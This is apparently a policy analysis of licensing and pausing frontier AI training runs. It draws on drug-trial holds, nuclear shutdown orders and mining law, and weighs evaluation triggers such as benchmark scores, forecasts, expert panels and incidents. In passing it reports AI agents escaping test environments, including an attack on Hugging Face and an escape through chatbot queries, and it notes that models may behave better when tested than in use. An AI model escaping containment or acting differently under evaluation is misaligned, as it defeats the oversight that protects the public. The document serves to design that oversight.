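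During the run, inspectors verify that the safety and security measures are in place, and the developer tests the checkpoints against its predictions. If a result falls outside the tolerance range, the developer must revise its predictions for the rest of the run. If the revised figures are much higher, it must also strengthen its safety and security measures. The board can pause training in extreme cases, such as when a model matches the best in the world a third of the way through the run and is still improving fast. It can also pause a run that it probably would not have authorised if it had seen the revised predictions at the start.

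Suppose the company in the invented run predicted that its model would complete 20–30% of a set of hacking tasks on day 60 and about 50% on day 100. On day 60 the model completes 45%, and the company now expects it to reach 80% by the end of the run. The board asks whether it would have let this company, with this security, train a model expected to reach 80%. It does not need to decide from scratch whether 45% is dangerous.

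This gives the regulator a baseline that the company wrote before it had sunk costs to protect. It also gives the company a reason to predict honestly, since a high prediction means paying for security it may not need and a low one risks a pause. The weak point is forecasting, because researchers can predict a model's average error from the computation used, but particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. Salvador accepts that an unusual model may need wide tolerance ranges, and a wide enough range can fit almost any result. Predictions are also little help once a test has become too easy, as the public exploit test did when Astra scored 100%.

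Salvador proposes using the training period to settle what the developer must prove before release. The agency would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan experiments to meet them, so that approval adds less delay at the end. The monitoring rules are less complete, because they let the board decide whether to pause training but do not specify what the developer would have to show to resume.

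### Permits in the model bills

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill relies more on automatic rules. It sorts AI systems into tiers of concern, and a developer training a medium-concern system must register its plan and test the system every month. If the system reaches a set score on any of several listed benchmarks, the developer must stop training and report the result. The system is then classed as high-concern, and the developer needs permits. The halt is quick and hard to lobby against because no official has to decide on it, but a badly chosen benchmark would stop harmless runs or miss dangerous ones. In the invented run, monthly tests would fall on about days 30, 60 and 90, so the test that the model failed would have been one of them.

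A developer applying for a training permit submits plans, which the agency scores on criteria that Mowshowitz lists. The developer must state the maximum capabilities it intends and why they are safe, offer a theory of how capabilities will develop, and plan what to do if the theory proves wrong, up to a full halt and a report to the government. It also needs a fixed compute budget, protection against the model escaping during training, and a plan for who will be told what as the run proceeds. Mowshowitz was impressed that the drafters had thought of these things but disliked the scoring, because a strong cybersecurity plan might make up for a poor halt plan and the company would not know beforehand what total was enough. A halt plan is better as a hard requirement for a licence.

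The bill also contains emergency powers for imminent threats from AI. These powers are necessary because a permit's conditions cover only dangers that somebody foresaw. The Center for AI Policy kept them in its 2025 version of the bill, which bases permits on audits by independent private firms. Using private auditors eases the government's shortage of expertise, but a developer that chooses and pays its auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

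### Bills in Congress

The earliest of the recent federal bills, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in the US Senate. The office would have had 90 days to review a model before deployment and could have prohibited deployment if the developer had not sufficiently reduced chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The bill defined "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company, so the office could not have prohibited internal use. The office would also have set standards for adversarial testing during training, but it could have prohibited a model only once the developer wanted to release it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A bill introduced later that year would have required the Energy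 Department to run standardised tests of advanced AI, some of them classified, according to Biometric Update.

Of the current bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives, comes closest to creating an authority that could act on a failed evaluation. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could be based on a preliminary judgement and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. An order could cover only part of the work, or apply only while specified safeguards were missing, and it would have to state the criteria for lifting it.

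The bill would also require the largest developers to retain a government-licensed private verifier with access to their records at any time. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary (Office of Representative Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, about twice what the invented run spends on computation.

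The bill's definitions could cause a dispute over whether the secretary can act in the middle of a run, though a small change in wording would settle it. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If the invented run used 1.5 × 10^26 operations in total, at a steady rate, it would have used only 0.9 × 10^26 by day 60 and would not pass the threshold until day 67. The company could argue that the secretary had no power before then. The secretary could reply that the bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of such a model, which suggests that the drafters meant to include unfinished models.

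The bill's "imminent" standard is easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of very serious harm, and an imminent one as a risk that is present or impending, so a present risk can qualify even if the harm itself is not close. A capable checkpoint on a poorly secured server might qualify. A test result that only fails to rule out a capability is a harder case, because the secretary would need a factual basis for finding that the risk exists.

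The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use that ground to repeat June's export controls, though they could perhaps use another, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. If a later licensing law authorized pause orders based on the same kind of risk, it would need to refer expressly to this section. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in committee.

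The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the House on the same day, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. It applies to large companies that offer their models to others, and only after an incident such as a loss of control "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A failed evaluation alone would not be enough. Whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify is arguable. It began in a structured test, but the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raised a different concern, that the Trump administration would decide when to use these powers.

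### The case against licensing

Some opponents think licensing is unconstitutional. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government order that prevents speech before it happens, and American courts rarely permit one. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s case about export licences for encryption software, a federal appeals panel held that source code could be protected speech and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion.

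The free-speech objection is strongest against a ban on publishing weights. An order to stop a training run restricts what a company does with its chips and leaves it free to publish research or criticise the government. The company could reply that stopping a printing press also restricts what somebody does with a machine. No court has settled which argument is better. Licensing can be lawful even when it plainly restricts speech, if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide promptly and bear the burden of proof, with rapid review by a court. Those safeguards are sensible for a pause order whether or not training counts as speech.

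Favouritism is a more practical worry. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model and denying it to the other, or holding back one company's release while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The 2024 model bill would let officials consider an applicant's reputation, and Mowshowitz fears they could use this to lock out newcomers or a company that had annoyed them. Precise rules leave less room for favouritism, but Mowshowitz points out that determined companies will exploit their wording, so rules without any discretion have to be stricter for everybody.

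The events of June happened without a statute, which weakens this as an argument against having one. The Center for American Progress itself wants Congress to consider a clear temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. A pause after a failed test is also easier to check for fairness than the initial grant of a licence. If the authority set the threshold before the run, outsiders with access to the results can compare its treatment of two companies, which would be much harder if its decisions rested on judgements of reputation.

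Licensing can also slow development. Salvador, who supports licensing, thinks that better training methods could bring many more companies within the rules and overwhelm the regulator, that small firms may struggle with the burden, and that slow approvals could erode America's lead. The cost of a delay depends on when it happens. If the hypothetical run waited 30 days for approval and the chips stood idle, the delay would cost $144 million. A two-week pause during the run would cost $67.2 million, but only runs that fail a test would be paused, so if one in ten failed, the average would be under $7 million per run. These figures exaggerate the difference, because a company awaiting approval could use its chips for something else. Even so, an authority worried about speed should probably keep the initial approval short and put more of its effort into checks during the run.

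The licensing authority can't drop the initial approval altogether. Without one, officials might first learn about the model, the data centre and the security arrangements on the day of the failed test, and the pause would last longer while they caught up. Speed alone also doesn't preserve a national lead, because a rival that steals the checkpoint gets the benefit of the training run without paying for it.

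The last common objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. High thresholds ease Smith's worry about entrenching the dominant companies, because they exempt companies that are not near the frontier. Keeping officials independent is harder. The 2024 model bill would exclude from senior posts anyone who had worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years. It would also bar senior officials from owning AI-related stocks and from lobbying for three years after they leave. Mowshowitz worries about the revolving door, but also that these limits are too harsh. Because so much of the expertise is in industry, an agency that followed them strictly might be independent but unable to judge whether a restart case was sound.

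## How other licensed activities are ordered to stop

For decades, regulators in medicine, nuclear power and mining have stopped work that a company had paid for and wanted to finish. Their powers differ most in how much the regulator must prove and what allows work to resume.

| Arrangement | Trigger and proof | Who decides | What stops | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
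| Clinical hold on a US drug trial | The regulator finds an unreasonable risk to patients, or too little information to judge the risk | A division director at the regulator | Enrolment and usually treatment | Treatment that a patient's safety requires | Notice from the regulator |
| Trial monitoring board | Interim results cross a statistical boundary or otherwise worry the board | The trial's sponsor, on the board's advice | Part or all of the trial | Medical follow-up | Usually nothing, because the trial is over |
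| Operating limit in a US reactor licence | A reading or a piece of equipment is outside a written limit | The plant's operators | The reactor, at once or when the repair time runs out | Cooling and monitoring | Repair or, for the gravest limits, the regulator's permission |
| Immediate order to a US nuclear licensee | "Adequate evidence" of a hazard or violation | The regulator | Whatever the order names | Cooling, security and repairs | A further order |
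| US mine withdrawal order | An inspector finds imminent danger | The inspector | Work in the dangerous area | Repairs there and work elsewhere | An inspector finds the danger and its causes gone |
| British prohibition notice | An inspector believes an activity risks serious injury | The inspector | The named activity | Other work | The company fixes the listed problems |
| US pause on gain-of-function research | A project belongs to a listed category | The White House and funding agencies | New federal funding | Exempt projects | A new review policy |

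### Drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a drug trial with an order called a clinical hold. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury as one ground for a hold. (A company files an IND, or investigational new drug application, before testing a medicine on people.) Another ground is that the application lacks the information needed to assess the risk, so FDA can stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous. This ground closely matches the case of an AI model whose developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

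Before placing a clinical hold on a drug trial, FDA tries to settle the problem with the company, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can impose the hold by telephone and then has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. New patients may not start the drug, and existing patients come off it unless FDA lets them continue for their own safety. FDA guidance distinguishes complete holds from partial ones, which might, for example, forbid a higher dose while the trial continues at a lower one. FDA's 2002 draft *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* also considered holds on a single study site where an investigator had submitted false information.

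To get a hold lifted, the company must answer every deficiency FDA cited. FDA then has 30 days to reply. Even if FDA misses that deadline, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) forbids the company to proceed until FDA notifies it that the hold is lifted.

A regulator can lift a hold quickly, only for the problem to recur. In July 2016, FDA stopped Juno Therapeutics' trial of JCAR015, a leukaemia treatment made from patients' own immune cells, after patients died of brain swelling. Juno blamed a chemotherapy drug that it had added to the preparatory treatment and proposed to drop it. FDA lifted the hold on 12 July, within a week of Juno announcing it. That November, two more patients developed fatal brain swelling. Juno then halted the trial itself, and it abandoned the treatment the following March. Juno's case for restarting had given a plausible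 cause and a matching remedy, but the explanation was wrong or incomplete. OpenAI's August restart had a similar weakness, and another escape followed within weeks.

Many large trials also have an independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians. Unlike the patients, their doctors and most of the sponsor's staff, the board knows who is receiving the drug, and it compares the groups at intervals agreed before the trial begins. It can only recommend stopping, but sponsors rarely refuse. On 2 December 2006, Pfizer ended a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug, in about 15,000 patients after the board counted 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group.

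Boards must allow for the false alarms that repeated checking produces. If researchers test a useless drug once at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. If they check five times as data accumulate, and stop at the first result that passes the 5% test, the chance rises to about 14%. Many boards therefore require stronger evidence at early checks. Under the commonly used O'Brien–Fleming rule, the first of five checks requires a difference of about 4.6 standard errors and the last about 2.0. (A standard error measures how far chance alone typically moves the result.) Boards often accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial when the drug seems to be doing harm.

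The hypothetical training run has ten tests. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The actual chance would be lower because each checkpoint resembles the one before, but an authority that orders more frequent tests should expect more false alarms.

### Operating limits in reactor licences

Every American reactor licence specifies in advance when the operators must shut the reactor down. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* requires limits, including safety limits on quantities, such as pressure, that could damage the barriers holding in radioactivity. Automatic protection must act before the reactor reaches a safety limit. If the reactor exceeds one, the operators must shut it down and get permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to restart it.

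The other kind, called limiting conditions for operation, sets the minimum performance of the equipment that keeps the plant safe. When a pump or sensor falls below its minimum, the operators either shut the plant down or follow a remedy written into the licence. Once they have fixed the equipment, they can usually carry on without asking for permission.

The remedies have deadlines. One NRC specification gives operators 48 hours to restore a failed protective channel. If they miss the deadline, they must put the plant into a state that doesn't require that channel. A default clause covers failures for which the licence has no specific remedy. Operators get one hour to prepare, then usually 6 hours to reach hot standby, 6 more to reach hot shutdown and 24 more to reach cold shutdown, or 37 hours in all.

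A reading outside the limit is enough proof to act on, so operators don't have to debate the danger first. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms works similarly. But engineers had to do a great deal of analysis beforehand to set the operating limits.

Nuclear regulators also had to consider whether stopping was safe. Shutting down a reactor disturbs it and may require the cooling equipment that has failed. NRC's *Issue 59* compared the risks of shutting down and continuing to run. It could draw on operating records, including 39 losses of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor, in 66 plant-years.

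### Immediate orders to nuclear plants

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders* lets the NRC suspend a licence immediately over dangers that the licence's terms do not cover. The NRC must first find that public health, safety or interest requires the suspension, or that a violation was wilful. If the company objects, the NRC's staff must show adequate evidence rather than "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

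The wilfulness ground applies regardless of how dangerous the violation was. In December 2004, NRC staff suspended two licences held by Safety Light Corporation. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2005), one of the two grounds was that the company had wilfully missed payments into its site clean-up fund. An AI authority could similarly stop a developer that hid a test result, even if the result was harmless.

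On 13 March 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours because of an error in a computer program. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the program to check whether pipes would survive an earthquake. The program added certain loads with their signs, so loads in opposite directions offset each other. If two components of an earthquake put loads of +3 and −4 on a pipe, the program would calculate a combined load of size 1. Accepted methods either add the sizes, which gives 7, or take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives 5.

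The NRC ordered the shutdowns although no pipe had failed. Its *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) explains that the argument that the pipes were strong enough depended on a faulty calculation, and that the NRC decided it would be "prudent to assume" that safety margins were reduced until someone had redone it. According to the order for the Surry plant in Virginia (NRC, 1979), the staff learned the cause at a meeting on 8 March, checked calculations at Stone & Webster's offices and issued the order five days later, on the 13th. *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (Fort Myers News-Press, 1979) reports that the five reactors had a combined capacity of 4,107 megawatts and that the NRC was not allowed to consider the economic consequences.

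Restarting took longer than the NRC had hoped. In its best-case schedule, the Maine Yankee plant would be running by the end of April, but the NRC did not lift that plant's order until 24 May, after 72 days (NRC, 1979). Surry's owner did not ask to restart its first reactor until 1 August. By then it had reanalysed 63 piping problems and found 19 that required physical changes, but only four of those involved excessive earthquake stress. Many of the other faults came from differences between the drawings and what the builders had installed.

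The NRC's *Order* let Surry 1 restart before the work was finished. Most of the 518 pipe supports outside the containment building still needed checking, though the company had dealt with the most important ones. The company had to finish the analysis within 60 days and report any support with too little margin within 24 hours of identifying it. It also had to shut the reactor down again if even a small earthquake occurred.

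The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because of its staff's conduct. On 24 March 1987, the NRC received a tip that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. A week later, it gave the Philadelphia Electric Company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running (NRC, *Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). The equipment had not failed, but the NRC no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would operate the plant safely (NRC, *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart*, 1988).

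The NRC kept Peach Bottom closed for two years. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost to the company at about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a fine. *Nuclear Regulation*, a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the NRC had no criteria for what it or the company should do after a shutdown. Engineers at Surry could redo the calculation, but no comparable test could show that Peach Bottom's managers had become more careful. An AI authority would face the same difficulty if a training run continued because staff dismissed an alarm, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

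The NRC has also stopped some plants because of problems found at others. In 1983, it ordered five reactors to close within 30 days for inspection after at least 11 others had developed cracked pipes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. One company's failed evaluation might similarly be grounds for testing a rival's model trained by similar methods.

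### Mines and other workplaces

Under the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*, a single inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine decides how far it extends and orders people out of that area. People needed to remove the hazard may stay, and under the U.S. Code's *30 USC 814*, officials, qualified representatives of the miners and consultants may also enter. The order lasts until an inspector determines that both the danger and its causes are gone, unless the Labor Department, a review commission or a court changes or cancels it.

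It can be hard to prove that a danger is "imminent". At the Cottonwood Mine in Utah, tests showed that the drivers of large diesel scoops had serious blind spots, and an inspector issued a withdrawal order. The review commission cancelled it on 31 October 1991. Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-285-R* summarises the reasoning, which was that the threat of death or serious injury had to be impending, and a hazard that might cause an accident some day was not enough. Many failed evaluations would similarly reveal a hazard without showing that harm was impending. The FRONTIER Act's broader definition of "imminent" avoids much of this problem.

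The mining statute has a slower procedure for dangers that are not yet imminent. It applies if existing technology cannot fix the conditions and nobody can give reasonable assurance that further mining will be safe. The inspector issues a notice, the Secretary of Labor investigates, and anyone affected can ask for a public hearing before the Secretary decides whether to close the area. This test would suit a model that nobody yet knows how to make safe. A public hearing would be less suitable because it could easily outlast the training run and would reveal security weaknesses.

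In most other American workplaces, inspectors cannot order people out. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can warn workers of an imminent danger and ask the employer to stop, but if the employer refuses, the Labor Department has to seek an order from a federal court. A judge is a useful check on an agency that might act out of favouritism, but going to court takes time, which would matter a great deal if an AI agent were already attacking other people's computers.

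Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a British inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice without going to court. The notice can take effect immediately if necessary, and it can also forbid an activity that has not yet begun. It lists what is wrong, and the company may resume once it has fixed those problems. Ignoring a notice is a crime that can lead to prison.

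An inspector's honest opinion can be wrong. In April 2013, inspectors judged that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck unsafe on a Chevron installation in the North Sea, and served a notice. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. A British inspector can act on a low standard of proof partly because the notice may cover only a staircase. The same standard would be harder to defend for an order that leaves 100,000 chips idle.

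### The pause on gain-of-function research

On 17 October 2014, the US government paused a whole category of research, as it had paused deepwater drilling in 2010. It stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding, public or private, to stop voluntarily. Mishaps with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories that summer had increased concern about such work.

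Officials did not have to show that any particular project was unsafe. The pause exempted testing of naturally occurring viruses unless researchers expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) initially stopped about 20 projects and later let roughly half resume. Some had been stopped because the definition was broad, including work to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test vaccines and treatments.

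The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the government adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them. No individual laboratory could have ended it sooner by improving its safety. If a training run were stopped on those terms, the company could do nothing to get it restarted. Withholding grants, the method used in the pause, also would not stop AI companies, because they mostly spend their own money.

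### What transfers to AI training

The reactor rules apply best to AI training, because most of their limits concern safeguards. A dangerous-capability evaluation may give an uncertain result, but a developer can tell whether its monitoring is running, whether its network is sealed and whether its emergency shutdown worked when last tested. A licence could set a minimum standard for each of these safeguards and require training to stop if a failure isn't repaired within a set time. For example, a developer might have an hour to restore failed monitoring before it had to save a checkpoint and halt. The authority could set these limits with the developer before the run, while neither is under pressure, and add capability thresholds as evaluations improve.

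The authority could also order partial stops for AI models, but it would have to define their scope differently. A mine inspector can rope off a tunnel, but a model may be on several clusters at once, so an order has to cover copies and activities as well as places. For instance, it might forbid further reinforcement learning and all internet access while allowing staff to test the model on an isolated machine.

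Stopping a training run is physically easier than stopping a reactor, because idle chips need no cooling and a saved checkpoint preserves the work. But AI training has no accepted equivalent of cold shutdown, a defined condition that operators know how to reach and inspectors know how to recognise. For a model, it would probably mean that training has stopped, no copy is running without permission, the developer knows where every copy is, and security staff are still guarding them. The standard reactor clause allows 37 hours to reach cold shutdown, whereas OpenAI's shutdown in July took at least nine days.

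Deadlines for the regulator are also worth copying, though 30 days is too long for many training runs. The hypothetical run has only 40 days left when it fails its test. The authority must also decide what happens if it misses its own deadline. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell a new medicine if FDA did not object within 60 days. Under a clinical hold, the trial stays stopped until FDA responds. That is safer, but it lets the regulator delay at the company's expense, so a missed deadline should at least send the case to a more senior official.

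### Where the analogy is weak

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether drug-style approval would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's veto over what the company does next. They argue that it works in medicine because the regulator can identify the product and the company, measure the main risks, and see that development and testing are taking place. They doubt that frontier AI yet meets these conditions.

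Identifying the product is harder for an AI model than for a drug, because a molecule stays the same from one trial to the next, while a model changes throughout training. Later fine-tuning and the software around the model can change its abilities again, so a hold on "the model" might miss a slightly altered descendant. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, with little risk of anyone seizing it for another use, whereas someone could steal an AI model's weights. Even physical products can be hard to recover. According to *Certified Safe*, an American company sold a medicine containing a poisonous solvent in 1937. FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it, but more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the last 234 gallons. If someone copied a model, officials might never know how many copies to look for.

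AI also has a much thinner accident record. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, and they have measurements and statistics for that risk. Officials may be unable to assign probabilities to the AI harms they can name, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI to pre-2008 stress tests of financial institutions, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn that a model might behave better in tests than in use.

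Regulators can't easily see what an AI company is doing, either. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and patients, and US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners as of May 2022. Far fewer outsiders watch AI developers, though data centre owners can notice a very large computation. In medicine, oversight also weakens once a company has its approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. An authority that lets training resume on a promise of later work, as the NRC did at Surry, would need to set a deadline and stop the run again if the developer missed it.

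*Certified Safe* is more optimistic. It argues that few companies can afford frontier training and that they develop models in similar stages, which gives a regulator natural points to intervene. It also cites the safety of American commercial aviation, where it counted two deaths from 2010 to 2024. But that record followed decades in which investigators learned from crashes. Carpenter and Ezell expect AI regulators to learn in a similar way, from lighter rules and better tests. They acknowledge that waiting is dangerous, because the worst accidents might leave no good opportunity to apply the lesson.

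Most of these objections are stronger against certifying a model as safe than against stopping a run. The FDA can put a clinical trial on hold because it lacks information, and the NRC closed five reactors because a calculation was wrong. Immature tests make a stop easier to justify but harder to end. The NRC could let the reactors restart because engineers agreed on how to add earthquake loads, but no agreed calculation can show whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or the testers failed to find it.

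## Deciding which result triggers action

An AI developer has to infer what its model can do from test scores, expert opinion and the model's behavior. Existing policies and proposals offer four kinds of trigger for action: a fixed test score, a departure from the developer's own forecast, experts' inability to rule out a danger, and an event such as a model leaving its test environment. Companies can game all four, and each can become outdated as models improve.

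### A fixed score

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill uses the simplest trigger, a fixed score that everyone knows in advance. As Mowshowitz reads it, a developer must stop training once its model scores 80% on any of the listed benchmarks. Most companies have avoided binding themselves this way. Of the twelve company policies METR compared in March 2025, xAI's and Magic's stood out for relying heavily on benchmark numbers.

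A threshold of 80% means little until someone specifies how to run the test. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models and found that a single choice in the testing software could move a score by more than 80 percentage points. In one case, the software cut off every answer at the first line break, so it recorded blanks for Qwen3.6, which wrote out its reasoning before answering. Letting the model finish and grading only its final answer raised the score by 85.9 points. A company that wanted to stay under 80% could leave such a fault uncorrected. A licence that uses a score therefore has to specify the whole procedure, including the instructions, the length of answer allowed and the grading.

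Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warns in a primer on company safety commitments that a model may seem to have a dangerous capability because it has memorised similar tasks. OpenAI built a new test for this reason after Astra scored 100% on the public one. Some tests mainly measure knowledge, and a model could know a great deal about computer security without being able to break into a system. In four of the eight benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, more than 95% of the questions tested knowledge rather than analysis.

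Fixed score thresholds become outdated quickly. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) described METR's attempt to write AI research tasks that would occupy a human expert for eight hours. Models already did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours, and Painter, METR's policy director, expected that even tasks this hard might soon be too easy. A year later, according to the summary *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic's model of that name had saturated all the company's task-based tests of automated AI research. Once every new model scores above 80%, a rule that stops training above that score will stop every run, and officials will have to replace the test or ignore it.

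### A departure from the forecast

The tolerance ranges in *Certified Safe* can catch a model that a fixed score would miss. In the earlier example, the model scored 45% on day 60, well above the forecast, so the tolerance rule would trigger that day. The company then expected the model to reach 80% by day 100. If it improved steadily toward that score, it would be at about 71% on day 90, the date of the last monthly test under the model bill, so the 80% rule would never stop the run.

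How well this works depends on how well developers can forecast. They are good at predicting loss, a model's average error in predicting text. *Meta Models* (2026) froze a forecast when a real pretraining run was less than 4% complete, and all 14 later readings fell inside its 90% interval. However, the run crashed before it was 15% complete, so nobody could check the forecast of the final loss.

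Particular abilities are harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On others, performance jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or followed no trend. Prediction methods are improving. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the histories of open models and predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2%, compared with 3.6% for a standard method. A licence could restrict this trigger to tests that have behaved predictably in the past.

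Reinforcement learning (RL) needs separate evidence. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked AI models to forecast the rest of partly completed RL runs. An 80% interval should contain the outcome 80% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's intervals contained it 85% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro's only 69%, because Gemini kept forecasting improvement after runs had levelled off. Even perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would make poor tolerance ranges, because one result in five would fall outside them. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one result outside the range would be 89% if the errors were independent. The authority would need much wider ranges, perhaps 99% intervals, and would then miss smaller deviations from the forecast.

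A developer can get around the rule by forecasting a more capable model than it expects. Salvador relies on the cost of extra security to deter this, but a company that already has strong security loses little by overstating its forecast. Almost no result would then exceed the forecast. The authority could compare each company's past forecasts with its results and reject a forecast that looked inflated.

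Forecasts fitted to an old trend also become less accurate when the trend changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Anthropic looks for such changes by splitting the trend at an earlier model and dividing the later slope by the earlier one, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Both figures indicate acceleration, but they would lead forecasters to expect very different models.

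The rule also misses a dangerous model if the company predicted its results correctly, because only a departure from the forecast triggers action. The authority therefore has to judge the forecast itself before the training run, and it still needs a limit on capability during the run. A score well below the forecast also deserves attention, because the testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do.

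### Expert judgement

OpenAI based its "cannot rule out" finding about Astra partly on expert judgement. Experts can notice that a test was too easy, or that the model nearly succeeded at something the test did not score. They can also consider events elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations.

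The licence has to specify whose concerns count and how many people must share them to trigger action. Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, and one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. Under a majority rule, that answer would not trigger action. But if one concerned person were enough, and each of 18 experts had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly alarmed, the panel would raise a false alarm about 60% of the time. A company that chose the panel could pick people who rarely worry, and it could also delay the question until the training run was over.

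Painter suggests a stricter meaning for "rule out", in which testers give the model harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail, and then argue that the dangerous task is harder still. A list of things the model did in testing is not enough, because it does not show the upper limit of what the model can do. This argument becomes harder to make with each generation of models. Eventually experts may be unable to rule out anything, and the trigger would apply to every frontier run from its first weeks. The authority would then have to base permission on the company's safeguards rather than on the model's inability.

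### Events

A breach of the test environment doesn't depend on how well testers drew out the model's abilities. Once the logs show that an agent reached the internet, the authority doesn't need a forecast or a panel. For this reason, Painter proposes incident reports as an alternative to capability tests.

A rule that penalises every recorded incident rewards companies for monitoring less, because they then record fewer incidents. A company may also argue about definitions. A narrow definition of "internet access", for example, might have excluded the chatbot queries in OpenAI's September escape. The licence could define a breach as any contact outside an approved list, which would cover routes that nobody has thought of yet, and could count a monitoring failure as an event too. Even then, an event can come too late, since the first sign of a dangerous capability might be an attack on somebody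 else's computers.

### Setting the alarm below the dangerous level

A test result is usually a lower bound on what a model can do, because weak elicitation can hide an ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, turned this into a simple model. Danger is a single scale, and the testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has revealed. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they have revealed the crossing of a threshold is

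1 − e^(−kx),

where x is how far the model has gone past the threshold and k is the sensitivity of the tests.

Suppose the tests' sensitivity, k, is 0.1 per point on a 100-point scale (an invented figure). The chance of detection is then zero when the model crosses the threshold, 63% when it is 10 points past, and 90% when it is 23 points past. An authority that wants a 90% chance of an alarm by the time a model becomes dangerous would therefore have to set the threshold 23 points below the dangerous level. Tests twice as sensitive would need half the margin. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests of much more severe dangers, so that a sudden jump in capability doesn't go unnoticed for long.

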